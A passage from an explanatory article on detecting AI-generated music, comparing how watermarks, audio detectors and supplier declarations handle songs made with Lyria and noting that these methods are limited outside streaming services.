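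| Human singer over a Lyria backing | May find the backing | May flag the whole song as AI | If the supplier declares it |
| AI-written song that people perform | Finds nothing | Finds nothing in the audio | If the supplier declares it |

For the last kind, the supplier's own statement is almost the only evidence. Someone could ask an AI model for a melody and lyrics, then record them with a live band. Every sound would come from a person, so the recording would contain no watermark or decoder trace. Lyrics detectors might flag the words, but their accuracy is limited.

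All of these methods also work best on a streaming service, where the company has the file and a place to display a label. Someone who hears a Lyria jingle in a podcast has no separate music file and no label to look at. They could save the episode, cut out the music and upload it to Gemini, but few people are curious enough to do that.
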